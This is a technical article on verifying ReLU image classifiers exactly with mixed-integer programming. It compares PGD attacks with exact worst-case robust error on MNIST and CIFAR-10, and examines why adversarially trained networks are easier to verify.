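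The small ConvNet that Tjeng and colleagues used has convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters followed by a layer of 100 units, for a total of 4,804 ReLUs on MNIST. Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the 3,136 ReLUs in the first layer. Bounding the other 1,668 could take two linear programs each, or 3,336 for every image.

Tjeng and colleagues avoid many of these by tightening the bounds progressively:

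1. Compute an upper bound with interval arithmetic. If it is 0 or less, the unit is always off, so stop.
2. Compute a lower bound with interval arithmetic. If it is 0 or more, the unit is always on, so stop.
3. If the unit is still undecided, repeat both steps with linear programs.

Stopping early does not loosen the formulation, because better bounds on a stable unit would not change its encoding. Suppose interval arithmetic places a unit's input between −3 and 5. If linear programs narrow the range to between 0.1 and 2, the unit is always on and needs no binary variable. If they narrow it only to between −1 and 2, the binary variable stays, but the triangle is smaller.

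A verifier could go further and keep the binary variables while it bounds each unit. With enough time, this would give the exact range of the unit's input. Even if the solver stops early, its best proven bound is valid. In their experiments, Tjeng and colleagues went no further than linear programs to compute these bounds.

They also compute all bounds over the perturbation box alone. A unit that switches on for some digits and off for others may still stay on for every image within 0.1 of one particular 7. The verifier could compute bounds over all possible images once and reuse them, but these would leave many more units undecided.

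The verifier can discard labels in a similar way. If a label's highest possible score in the box is below another label's lowest possible score, the first label can never have the top score, so the verifier removes it from the comparison, along with its binary variable.

### The toy network at ε = 0.4

The two-input network from the earlier sections has the margin 1 − h1 − h2, where h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 − x2). At ε = 0.4, the input to each hidden unit ranges from −0.8 to 0.8.

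Interval arithmetic allows h1 and h2 to reach 0.8 at the same time, so its lower bound on the margin is only 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6.

The linear relaxation, which is the same as Planet's, gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1.2, so the margin is at least −0.2. This bound is tighter but still doesn't prove robustness, even though the true minimum margin is 0.2.

One solution of this linear program is x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0, with both binary variables at 0.75 and both hidden outputs at 0.6. In the real network, that input gives hidden outputs of 0.4 and a margin of 0.2. So after one linear program, the smallest margin must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The solver now splits on h1.

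| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | −0.2 | Split on h1 |
| h1 off | 0.2 | None, proved |
| h1 on | −0.2 | Split on h2 |
| h1 on, h2 on | 0.2 | None, proved |
| h1 on, h2 off | 0.2 | None, proved |

With h1 off, only h2 can lower the margin, and h2 is at most 0.8. With h1 on, the bound does not improve. At x1 = x2 = 0.4, h1 is 0.8, and the relaxation still allows h2 to be 0.4, although its true value is 0. This error disappears only after the split on h2.

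The solver finishes after five linear programs. It doesn't need to split on h2 in the half where h1 is off, so it ends with three cases instead of four. The saving is tiny here, but in a larger network a case that the solver drops early may contain thousands of further combinations.

### How much each step saves

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much each of their improvements helped by removing them one at a time. They used a small ConvNet trained to minimize a provable upper bound on its worst-case loss, and checked its robustness on MNIST test images at ε = 0.1.

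| Version | Presolve, mean seconds | Main search, mean seconds | Total, mean seconds | Mean cases explored | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 | 0% |
| No progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds not restricted to the box | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 0.47% |
| Single constant M in place of l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 | 3% |

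Without progressive tightening, the verifier uses linear programs from the start. It reaches the same bounds and explores the same number of cases, but takes about twice as long.

If the verifier ignores the box, it can compute the bounds once, in about an hour, and reuse them across images. This makes presolve faster for each image, but the bounds are so loose that the main search takes about 700 times as long.

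Using the single constant slows verification the most, by a factor of about 1,300. Presolve takes nearly all of the extra time, probably because the linear programs that bound the later layers also use the looser relaxation.

With everything included, the solver settled more than 95 percent of the images without splitting on any binary variable, so most of the work of exact verification on this network was computing good bounds. This result depends on how the network was trained, and PGD-trained networks of the same shape are much slower to verify.

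Four earlier MILP verifiers had no public code, so the experiment also had to substitute for a direct comparison with them. Three used a single constant, and the fourth did not restrict its bounds to the box. Tjeng and colleagues inferred that their verifier would be at least ten times faster than the fourth and several orders of magnitude faster than the other three. The effects are large enough to make this plausible, but other differences between the programs could change the ratios.

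### Faster than Reluplex, tighter than relaxation alone

Weng and colleagues timed Reluplex on MNIST networks with 20 units per layer. It took an average of 38 seconds to 6 minutes per image to find the exact L∞ distance to a chosen label with two layers, and 4.7 to 12.6 hours with three. Tjeng and colleagues solved the same kind of problem 100 to 1,000 times faster, and a thousandfold speedup would reduce 12.6 hours to about 45 seconds.

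Weng and colleagues ran everything on one processor core, while Tjeng and colleagues had eight. This difference might account for a factor of about eight, which still leaves a large advantage for the MILP.

Tjeng and colleagues also compared the exact distances with the lower bounds that incomplete verifiers can guarantee. Under L∞ distance, the best guaranteed bound was less than half the true minimum. Weng and colleagues' Reluplex figures show the same gap.

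| Layers of 20 units | Target label | Best guaranteed distance | Exact distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Second most likely | 0.020 | 0.041 | 48% |
| Two | Random | 0.032 | 0.078 | 41% |
| Two | Least likely | 0.046 | 0.117 | 39% |
| Three | Second most likely | 0.017 | 0.042 | 40% |
| Three | Random | 0.025 | 0.068 | 36% |
| Three | Least likely | 0.033 | 0.104 | 31% |

Solving the triangle relaxation with linear programs at every layer gives the best guaranteed distances. An MILP solver has essentially the same guarantees before its first split, so on these networks more than half of the provable distance came from the search that follows.

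The gap widens with the third layer, which suggests that it would be even larger in deep networks. But these networks weren't trained to be easy to verify, and a relaxation can prove much more when training explicitly keeps it tight.

### Tighter encodings

The triangle is the tightest possible relaxation of a ReLU given only the range of its input. But that input is a weighted sum of other variables, and the solver has their ranges too. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows how much tighter the relaxation can be when it also uses those ranges.

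At the corner x1 = 0.4, x2 = −0.4 of the toy network's box, the first unit's input is 0, so h1 must be 0. The triangle allows h1 = 0.4 there because it depends only on the sum of x1 and x2. The error can grow with the number of inputs. For a unit that adds 784 values, each between −0.1 and 0.1, the triangle allows an output of 39.2 at some corners where the true output is 0.

Anderson and colleagues add inequalities that involve the individual inputs. On the toy network at ε = 0.4, two of them are

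h1 ≤ 0.4 + x2

h2 ≤ 0.4 − x2

The first inequality holds because x1 is at most 0.4 and 0.4 + x2 is never negative. The second holds for the same reasons with the sign of x2 reversed. Adding the two gives h1 + h2 ≤ 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2. The first linear program now gives the exact answer, so the solver does not need to split.

The full set of these inequalities gives the tightest possible linear relaxation of a single ReLU over a box, but generally not of a whole network. The toy network is an exception. A unit with n inputs can have up to 2ⁿ inequalities, but finding the one that the current solution violates most takes time proportional to n, so the solver can add them only as needed.

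Anderson and colleagues tried this on an MNIST network with 692 ReLUs, using 100 problems at ε = 0.1 with a limit of 30 minutes each. The average time fell from 1,233 seconds with the standard encoding to 174 seconds. The standard encoding timed out on 79 of the 100 problems. On a second network, trained with a penalty on large weights, the average fell from 435 seconds to 9.

*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) builds a tighter encoding from the start instead of adding inequalities during the search. It divides each unit's inputs into groups and represents the sum of each group with an extra variable. Using a single group is equivalent to the standard encoding, and using one group per input gives the tightest relaxation of the unit. Intermediate numbers of groups balance the tightness of the relaxation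 against the size of the encoding.

Across several kinds of problem, these encodings solved 25 percent more cases within an hour and were 2.2 times faster on average. Two groups were often enough. On one convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.05, they raised the number of verification problems solved from 82 to 92 out of 100. On the problems that every version solved, they cut the average time from 199 seconds to 27.

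More groups did not always help. On the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks, at ε = 0.01, the solver solved 40 problems with the standard encoding, 72 with two groups and 35 with four. Extra groups add variables, which make each linear program slower to solve, and the solver may have to work through thousands of these programs.

*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) removes some of the binary variables. When the output of a unit in the last hidden layer raises the margin, a solver minimizing the margin will make that output as small as possible, and the inequalities y ≥ x and y ≥ 0 stop it at max(x, 0). The unit therefore needs no binary variable, for the same reason that the L1 distance needs none. In that layer, only units that lower the margin need one, because the solver would otherwise make their outputs too large.

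If half the weights are positive and half are negative, this removes half of the last hidden layer's binary variables. It would not help on the toy network, where both units lower the margin. The new encoding alone cut verification time by up to 34.4 percent compared with a standard MILP. Xu and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, the binary variables of the earlier layers cannot be reduced in this way.

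But a verifier can still use the idea in those layers during presolve, when it computes each layer's bounds by treating that layer as the last one. A complete verifier built on this principle was up to 58.3 percent faster than MIPVerify, which Tjeng and colleagues had released.

Even so, a few hundred ReLUs can be too many. Liao and colleagues ran a full MILP for up to 10,000 seconds per image on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 units, at ε = 0.026. It proved 40 percent of the images robust, while attacks had shown only that at most 90 percent were.

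Their own method gives up exactness for most of the network. It first briefly runs α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier, to settle the easy images. For the rest, it bounds the units one after another with small MILPs, each with binary variables for only a few earlier ReLUs and relaxations of the others. To choose those few, it solves one linear program and estimates from the solution how much each ReLU's relaxation error affects the bound.

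On six networks that were hard to verify, this left 8 to 15 percent of the images undecided, compared with 20 to 58 percent for α,β-CROWN alone with a limit of 2,000 seconds. The proofs are valid, but the method is no longer complete.

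## How far PGD was from the exact worst case

The exact distances from 2017 covered at most 10 images and were used to test the Carlini-Wagner attack, not PGD. The MILP solver was fast enough to check PGD on a whole test set. Tjeng and colleagues ran both on all 10,000 MNIST test images and counted the images for which a counterexample existed but PGD failed to find one.

### An exact count at ε = 0.1

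The network had two layers of 200 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues trained it at ε = 0.15 against a 200-step PGD attack, with a penalty on the size of its first-layer weights, and tested it at ε = 0.1. The solver reached a definite answer for every image in about 10 hours on eight processor cores.

PGD gave an adversarial error of 9.03 percent. The exact figure was 9.74 percent, so PGD missed 71 of the 974 images on which the network can fail. The exact error was much closer to the PGD figure than to the best upper bound proven before then, which was 15.41 percent.

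The 974 images include 402 that the network mislabels without any change, which don't count as successes for PGD. The other 572 are breakable, meaning that the network labels them correctly but some allowed change makes it fail. PGD broke 501 of them and missed 71, or about one in eight. Those misses shift the estimate of the network's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, though they matter more if the goal is to find counterexamples. An image that survived the attack was still very likely to be robust, since only 71 of the 9,097 survivors were not.

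The result for a PGD-trained small ConvNet is much less precise. PGD found an error of 4.10 percent, and the solver raised this to 4.21 percent by finding more counterexamples. The solver reached its limit of 20 minutes per image on another 3 percent without an answer, so the true error lies between 4.21 and 7.21 percent. Leaving out the 96 images that the network mislabels anyway, PGD broke 314 images out of between 325 and 625 that can be broken, so it may have found anywhere from half to nearly all of them.

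### The gap at larger radii

Xiao and colleagues used the same solver on small ConvNets trained at several radii. They combined PGD training with penalties and pruning that make a network faster to verify, so the solver could finish checking most images within its two-minute limit. Their test attack was 40-step PGD.

| Data | ε | Ordinary accuracy | PGD accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | Breakable images PGD missed |
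|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33–94.38% | 17–18% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 98.10% | 93.14% | 89.79–89.98% | 39–40% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.33% | 92.05% | 80.68–81.70% | 66–68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93–47.79% | 16–26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27–22.74% | 23–32% |

The last column is calculated from the others. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, for example, PGD broke 5.3 percent of the test images, but at least 15.6 percent could be broken.

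PGD overstated robust accuracy by less than one point at the smallest radius and by more than ten at the largest. At a radius of 0.3, the MNIST network trained for that radius has a PGD accuracy only 3 points below that of the first network at 0.1, but its exact robust accuracy is about 13 points lower.

The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, at 2.1 to 4.0 points for ε = 2/255 and 4.0 to 6.5 points for ε = 8/255. The CIFAR-10 radii are also much smaller, as even 8/255 is only about 0.03.

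One of the penalties pushes ReLUs to be stable. A unit that is off throughout the box passes no gradient back, so this penalty might have made the networks harder to attack with PGD. Xiao and colleagues also trained control networks without it. At ε = 0.3, the MNIST control had a PGD accuracy of 91.64 percent, while its exact robust accuracy was at most 83.83 percent. PGD missed more than half of the breakable images on the control too, so the stability penalty cannot be the main cause of the gap.

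The control still used a weight penalty and some pruning. For PGD training without these additions, the size of the gap is unknown. Xiao and colleagues tested such a network at ε = 0.1, and with an hour per image, the solver proved it robust on only 19 of the first 100 images. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, reported no useful upper bound on the adversarial error of their PGD-trained networks.

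A solver with a time limit can also find fewer adversarial examples than PGD. On the CIFAR-10 control at ε = 8/255, the solver's counterexamples showed that robust accuracy was at most 33.46 percent, while PGD's showed that it was at most 31.28 percent. PGD must have broken some images on which the solver ran out of time. The solver proved only 7.09 percent of the images robust, so the exact robust accuracy could be anywhere from 7.09 to 31.28 percent.

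Xiao and colleagues also trained a larger ConvNet for each setting, but verified only the first 1,000 test images. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the solver gave a definite answer for all of them and found a robust accuracy of 95.60 percent, compared with a PGD accuracy of 96.58 percent. At ε = 0.3, the robust accuracy was at most 83.70 percent, compared with a PGD accuracy of 93.25 percent. The PGD accuracies appear to cover the full test set, so the comparison is rough, but a difference of almost ten points is too large to be explained by the choice of images.

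### The same trend without PGD training

The gap between PGD and the exact worst case also grows with ε on networks trained without PGD attacks. Tjeng and colleagues measured it on small ConvNets trained with certified training, which minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. Gowal and colleagues used interval bound propagation, a form of certified training that computes this bound with interval arithmetic.

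| Training | ε | PGD error | Exact error | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, a new network for each ε | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.27 |
| | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.14 |
| | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 3.09 |
| | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 9.76 |
| Interval bounds, one network trained at 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.90% | at most 4.48% | at most 0.58 |
| | 0.3 | 6.12% | at most 8.05% | at most 1.93 |
| | 0.4 | 10.34% | at most 14.88% | at most 4.54 |

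Part of this growth is expected, because more images become breakable as ε increases. But the share of breakable images that PGD missed also rose, from 11 percent at ε = 0.1 to 43 percent at ε = 0.4 on the networks in the first four rows.

The last three rows give only upper limits because Gowal and colleagues counted unresolved images as failures. They also used a stronger attack, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, which probably helps explain why the gaps are smaller.

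How close PGD comes to the exact worst case depends on the network as well as the radius. On another certified network, with a single layer of 500 ReLUs, PGD found an error of 11.51 percent at ε = 0.1, but Tjeng and colleagues showed that the true error was at least 14.36 percent. PGD therefore missed at least 19.8 percent of the breakable images, far more than on the other networks at the same radius.

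### Why PGD misses counterexamples

PGD climbs the loss from its starting point, so it finds a counterexample only if it starts in a suitable basin of attraction, a set of points from which the climb ends at a misclassified image. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, the chance of success with one random start is therefore the fraction of the box that such basins fill.

On the two-input network at ε = 0.6, where the exact smallest margin is −0.2, these basins fill all of the box except the flat quarter. PGD succeeds 75 percent of the time, while guessing at random would succeed only about 9 percent of the time, which is the share of points in the box that are counterexamples.

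A flat region is only one way to fail. PGD can also climb in the wrong direction, as on a network with a single input x and the margin

margin = 1 + 0.5·x − 13·max(0, x − 0.5)

The original input is x = 0, where the margin is 1. The margin shrinks slowly as x decreases from 0.5, so PGD started to the left of 0.5 moves left and stops at the edge of the box, where the network is still correct for any ε below 2. The margin drops steeply as x increases from 0.5 and reaches zero at x = 0.6, so the minimum adversarial distortion is 0.6. PGD finds a counterexample only if it starts to the right of 0.5.

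The share of the box to the right of 0.5 falls from 29 percent at ε = 1.2 to 9 percent at ε = 0.61, where the nearest counterexample is barely inside the box. The chance that ten random restarts all fail therefore rises from 3 percent to 39 percent.

Tjeng and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real networks. For each of the four certified ConvNets in the table, they grouped the MNIST images by exact minimum distortion and recorded how often PGD succeeded from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, and its success rate fell sharply as the distortion approached ε. At the same distortion, it generally succeeded less often on the networks trained for larger radii.

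Restarting PGD from more random points does not always help. Gowal and colleagues show an example in which a small convolutional network classifies a handwritten 8. At ε = 0.1, PGD took 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, and the network still labeled the image correctly. An exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the network label it a 2.

Adversarial training may produce more cases like this. It corrects the network on the altered images PGD finds, so the remaining counterexamples are more likely to be ones PGD has trouble reaching. It also tends to push counterexamples away from the original image, and those that end up just inside the box are the hardest to find. Both effects can occur without the broken gradients that undermined earlier defenses.

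Tjeng and colleagues noted that someone could exploit this gap by training a network to have as many counterexamples as possible at distances just below ε. The network would look robust when tested with PGD but still be vulnerable. *SoundnessBench* (2024) later hid counterexamples in networks to catch faulty verifiers. If a verifier proves a network robust on a box known to contain a counterexample, the verifier has a bug.

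Of the 26 networks in *SoundnessBench*, 22 had at least seven counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. These lay very close to the decision boundary, so the network mislabeled them by only a small margin. A counterexample just inside the box also tends to be mislabeled by a small margin, because the margin has little room to fall below zero. The 2025 solver competition included a version of SoundnessBench, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

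### Nearly exact, or a weak test?

At ε = 0.1, PGD overstated robust accuracy by 0.7 points on the fully connected PGD-trained network and by about 0.8 points on the regularized ConvNet. These gaps are small enough for most comparisons between networks, but only because few images were breakable, and PGD missed between an eighth and a fifth of those.

The ten-point gap at ε = 0.3 could mean that gradient attacks in general fail at large radii, or only that 40 steps of PGD were a weak test. The exact results show that the isolated bad points, which random restarts could not rule out, can be common. They do not refute the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that no gradient attack would do much better than PGD, because a MILP solver is not a gradient attack.

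Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. They first applied much stronger gradient attacks, including two versions of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts each, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on every image that survived. The table covers the five adversarially trained networks, one of which mixed adversarial with certified training. It leaves out images that the network mislabels before any attack.

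| Network | ε | Proved robust | Broken by strong attacks | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 0.3 | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 |
| MNIST, model B | 0.3 | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 |
| CIFAR-10, model C | 2/255 | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 |
| CIFAR-10, model D | 2/255 | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 |
| CIFAR-10, model E | 2/255 | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 |

On model A, only 47 of 10,000 test images remained undecided, so the exact robust accuracy lies between 81.71 and 82.18 percent. Even if all 47 were breakable, the strong attacks would have overstated it by less than half a point. The ConvNet of Xiao and colleagues has almost the same exact robust accuracy at this radius, but 40-step PGD was off by more than ten points on that network.

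This makes a weak attack the more likely explanation for most of the ten-point gap, but doesn't prove it. The two networks differ in size and training, and the extra penalties may have made one of them harder to attack. Running the stronger attacks on the regularized networks would settle the question. Model B, which has the same layers as the small ConvNet, leaves more room for doubt because 616 of its images are undecided, so even the strong attacks could have missed up to a fifth of the breakable ones.

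The stronger test runs two attacks, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. That is a million steps per image, before counting separate runs for each wrong label. One run of the older attack takes 40 steps.

### An attack that borrows the verifier's search

Some of the undecided images did have adversarial examples, but finding them took a different kind of search from PGD. Each on/off pattern of the ReLUs corresponds to a region of the box where the network is linear, and within one region a linear program cannot get stuck in a local optimum as PGD can. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) had already proposed an attack that optimizes over these regions. The difficulty is choosing which regions to search.

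Zhang and colleagues choose them with branch and bound. A verifier has to eliminate every case, so it usually splits the case with the worst bound next, and its search tree grows wide but stays shallow. An attack needs only one counterexample, so it can abandon most cases and go deep into a few. Theirs works as follows:

1. Run PGD from many starting points and keep the near misses, which are altered images that the network still labels correctly but only by a small margin.
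2. Fix eight ReLUs at a time, which splits each case into 256 smaller ones. Use α,β-CROWN to compute a lower bound on the margin in each, and discard every case whose bound is positive.
3. Pick some of the remaining cases at random, favoring those with the lowest bounds, and split them again.
4. Give the most promising cases to a MILP solver. To shrink the problem further, also fix the ReLUs on which all the near misses agree.
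5. Meanwhile, take a near miss, keep most of its on/off pattern, and free only the ReLUs on which the near misses disagree. Let a MILP solver search the patterns that this allows.

Steps 4 and 5 produce new near misses, which guide the next round. A failed attack does not prove that the image has no counterexample, because step 3 drops cases that may contain one.

The attack broke 20 of the 47 undecided images on model A and 32 of the 616 on model B. On the CIFAR-10 networks, it broke 3 of 151, 1 of 265 and 6 of 914. It also broke 26 of 1,207 on a sixth network. The paper's main text groups this network with the adversarially trained ones, but according to the appendix it had ordinary training.

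With an hour per image, a plain MILP solver broke 20 images on each model. This matched the new attack on model A, but the new attack broke more images on model B and took under three minutes per success there, compared with an average of 37 minutes for the solver. Six attacks that search among images rather than on/off patterns did much worse. The best of them, a random search called Square Attack, broke 4 images on model A and 3 on model B.

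Zhang and colleagues also tested their attack with parts of it disabled. On model B, a top-down tree search using the verifier's bounds found counterexamples for only 6 images. Adding the search around near misses raised this to 31. So for most of these images, PGD had come close to a counterexample, and the solver found it by switching some ReLUs on or off.

The new counterexamples lower the upper bound on exact robust accuracy only slightly, from 82.18 to 81.98 percent on model A and from 73.62 to 73.30 percent on model B. Most of the undecided images stayed undecided. They may be robust, though the verifier could not prove it, or they may have counterexamples that even this attack did not find.

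Verifiers now run PGD first, because finding a counterexample quickly avoids a long search for a proof that does not exist. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, ran PGD first in α,β-CROWN and attempted a proof only if PGD found no counterexample. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, with a limit of 200 seconds per problem, the combination settled 141 of 200 problems.

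## Whether adversarial training makes a network easier to verify

In the 2017 experiment, Reluplex finished 81 of the 90 searches on the PGD-trained network but only 38 on the standard one. Under L1 distance, it finished 64 and 6, respectively. Carlini and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Of the L∞ searches, 35 finished on both networks, 46 only on the PGD-trained network and 3 only on the standard one. The searches covered only ten images and one pair of networks, so another pair might show a smaller difference, but a few unusual searches are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

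The PGD-trained network was easier to verify despite two differences that could be expected to make it harder. Its adversarial examples were farther away, so the binary search had a wider range to narrow down. The attack's starting distances averaged 0.219, compared with 0.063 on the standard network, which works out at about eight queries instead of six. The boxes were also more than three times as wide, and a wider box usually leaves more ReLUs unstable.

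Later evidence makes it seem less likely that developers can train for robustness with PGD and then get proofs with little extra computation. PGD training probably makes small networks easier to verify than standard training does, at least at a fixed radius. But networks trained with PGD alone have remained very hard to verify, and the PGD-trained networks that solvers handled well usually also had a penalty on their weights.

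### More stable ReLUs

Carlini and colleagues first suspected that the PGD-trained network made less use of its ReLUs. To check, they counted how many ReLUs switched on or off between the original image and the adversarial example the search had found. They found no statistically significant difference between the two networks and rejected the idea.

Tjeng and colleagues came to a different view by counting the ReLUs their verifier could not prove stable. At ε = 0.1, their PGD-trained fully connected network averaged only 55 such units out of 400. They believe robustness itself makes units stable. A robust network has to ignore small changes to an image but still tell different digits apart, and it can do both if its units switch on or off between images but rarely within the box around one image.

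The two counts measure different things. Suppose a unit's input is 0.3 on the original image and 1.1 on the adversarial example, but falls to −0.7 elsewhere in the box. The unit is on for both images, so Carlini and colleagues would not count it, but it is still unstable and a verifier may have to split on it. Tjeng and colleagues' count can be too high, because it includes units that never switch but whose computed bounds are too loose to prove it.

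On the 35 shared searches, the nearest adversarial example was about four times as far from the original image on the PGD-trained network. If roughly the same number of units switched along this longer path, fewer switched over the same distance, on average. This is an inference, since Carlini and colleagues did not publish a switching rate, and the lack of a significant difference in the counts doesn't prove that they were equal. But a lower rate would reconcile the two findings, because the PGD-trained network could then have fewer unstable units at any given radius.

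Even so, fewer switches per unit of distance would not explain why Reluplex finished 81 searches instead of 38. Each search closed in on the nearest adversarial example, so the boxes were about four times as wide on the PGD-trained network. With a quarter as many switches per unit of distance, a box four times as wide could leave about as many units unstable as before.

Tjeng and colleagues also had no standard network of the same shape whose count they could compare with their 55 unstable units. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) provides such a comparison for a seven-layer convolutional network trained in several ways. Mao and colleagues applied 50 random changes to each image and recorded which ReLUs switched. Far fewer switched after either adversarial or certified training than after standard training.

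Random changes can miss some switches, so this method gives a lower bound on the number of unstable units. The PGD-trained networks also had a penalty on their weights, which may account for part of the difference. This comparison is still the best evidence that adversarially trained networks have fewer units that actually switch.

However, robust training does not guarantee stable units. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) proposes a training method that rewards consistent unit behavior. It reports that one MNIST network had virtually no stable units at ε = 0.3 when trained with competing methods.

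### Sparser weights

PGD training might also help by making the weights sparse, meaning that many of them are zero or close to it. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model with two labels, whose margin is

margin = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

An attacker who changes each input xᵢ by δᵢ changes the margin by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε, so the attacker does best to choose −ε where the weight is positive and ε where it is negative. Each input then lowers the margin by ε·|wᵢ|, and together they lower it by

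ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the weights. With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, for example, the attacker can lower the margin by 0.35. (The formula ignores the rule that pixels must stay between 0 and 1, which can only weaken the attack.)

Adversarial training rewards a large margin after this reduction, so it favors weights with a small L1 norm. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare it to L1 regularization, which adds a multiple of the L1 norm to the training loss. This penalty pushes every nonzero weight toward zero with equal strength, however small the weight, so it tends to make many small weights exactly zero.

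Adversarial training is not quite the same as adding an L1 penalty, though, because it puts ε‖w‖₁ inside the loss function. Once the worst-case margin on an image is comfortably positive, the usual classification loss is nearly flat, so that image hardly changes the weights any more. An explicit L1 penalty keeps pushing the weights toward zero whatever the margin, which may be one reason why adding it to PGD training makes such a difference in practice.

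No formula this simple holds for networks with several layers. Xiao and colleagues report, without giving figures, that PGD-trained networks often have many layers with sparse weights.

Sparse weights can speed up verification in two ways. Every zero weight removes a term from the linear programs, which makes them faster to solve. Sparsity can also make units stable. In the first layer, a unit's input can vary within the box by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction, where w now stands for that unit's weights. Suppose the input is 0.5 on the original image and ε is 0.1. If the L1 norm is 10, the input ranges from −0.5 to 1.5 and the unit is unstable. If the norm is 4, the input ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 and the unit is always on.

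It helps to remove weights that widen the range but contribute little to the unit's input. For example, a weight on a black pixel adds nothing to the input on the original image, but an attacker can use it by making the pixel lighter. Shrinking all the weights and the constant by the same factor would not help, because the 0.5 would shrink along with the range.

Tjeng and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity on the certified network that has a single layer of 500 ReLUs. They set the smallest 80 percent of the first-layer weights and the smallest 25 percent of the output-layer weights to zero, then scaled up the remaining weights to keep each layer's L1 norm the same. The mean verification time fell from 312 seconds to 70, and the share of images that timed out fell from 16.5 percent to 3.2 percent. Ordinary test error rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 percent.

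When the researchers zeroed 90 percent of the first-layer weights, the mean verification time fell further to 22 seconds, but test error rose to 4.93 percent. This is good evidence that sparsity speeds up verification, because they changed nothing else about the network. It doesn't show whether PGD training creates enough sparsity on its own.

### Larger margins

A network can be easy to verify even if many of its ReLUs are unstable. A relaxation underestimates the smallest margin by some slack. If the smallest margin is larger than the slack, the verifier can complete the proof without splitting.

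At ε = 0.4, for example, the two-input network from the earlier sections has a smallest margin of 0.2, but the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.2. The slack is 0.4, and the solver has to split. Changing the margin from 1 − h1 − h2 to 1.5 − h1 − h2 leaves the hidden units the same, with both still unstable, but raises the smallest margin to 0.7 and the relaxation's bound to 0.3. Because that bound is positive, the solver finishes after one linear program.

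PGD training raises the margin on the worst images that the attack finds, so looser bounds could plausibly be enough to verify the network. None of these studies measured the margin and the slack in the bounds separately on standard and PGD-trained networks, so the evidence is indirect.

Some of the difference in verification speed comes from how many labels the verifier can rule out before the main search. It can rule out more when the scores are far apart or the bounds are tight. Across the five networks that Tjeng and colleagues compared, verification tended to be faster when the verifier could rule out more labels. It could not rule out any on the slowest network, the one with 500 ReLUs.

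Xiao and colleagues' timings also suggest that unstable units are only part of the explanation. The table shows their small MNIST ConvNets trained without the penalty on unstable ReLUs, each verified at its own training radius.

| Radius | Unstable ReLUs | Mean search time | Images unresolved after 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 278 | 6.4 seconds | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 198 | 9.4 seconds | 4.3% |
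| 0.3 | 161 | 11.8 seconds | 5.8% |

The number of unstable ReLUs fell by 42 percent from the first network to the last, yet the search took almost twice as long. Smaller margins could explain this, because it is harder to keep the true label ahead throughout a larger box. The contrast is greater between two networks that Xiao and colleagues trained with an added penalty on unstable ReLUs. The CIFAR-10 network had 54 unstable units at ε = 8/255 and took 22 seconds per image, while the MNIST network had 101 at ε = 0.1 and took half a second. The CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values, which makes each linear program larger, so margins may not be the only reason for the difference. Xiao and colleagues note that some images took a long time despite having few unstable ReLUs, but they do not identify the cause.

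Soltanalian notes that his hardness result for networks with random noise in their weights does not rule out fast exact algorithms when the number of unstable units is bounded or when training produces suitable margins.

Larger margins are a poor explanation for the 2017 result. Each finished search had determined the distance to the nearest adversarial example to within 0.001, so its last queries covered boxes that ended almost exactly at that example. In such a box, the target label's score nearly reaches those of the other labels on either network, so the margin is small. Sparse weights are a better candidate because they would help at any radius, but Carlini and colleagues did not report how sparse their two networks were.

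### PGD training without a weight penalty

Tjeng and colleagues trained their fully connected network with both PGD and an L1 penalty on its first-layer weights, according to their appendix. The 55 unstable units therefore reflect both PGD training and the penalty, although the paper describes the network as evidence that adversarial training "alone" makes many more ReLUs stable. The appendix also lists an L1 penalty on every layer of their PGD-trained ConvNet.

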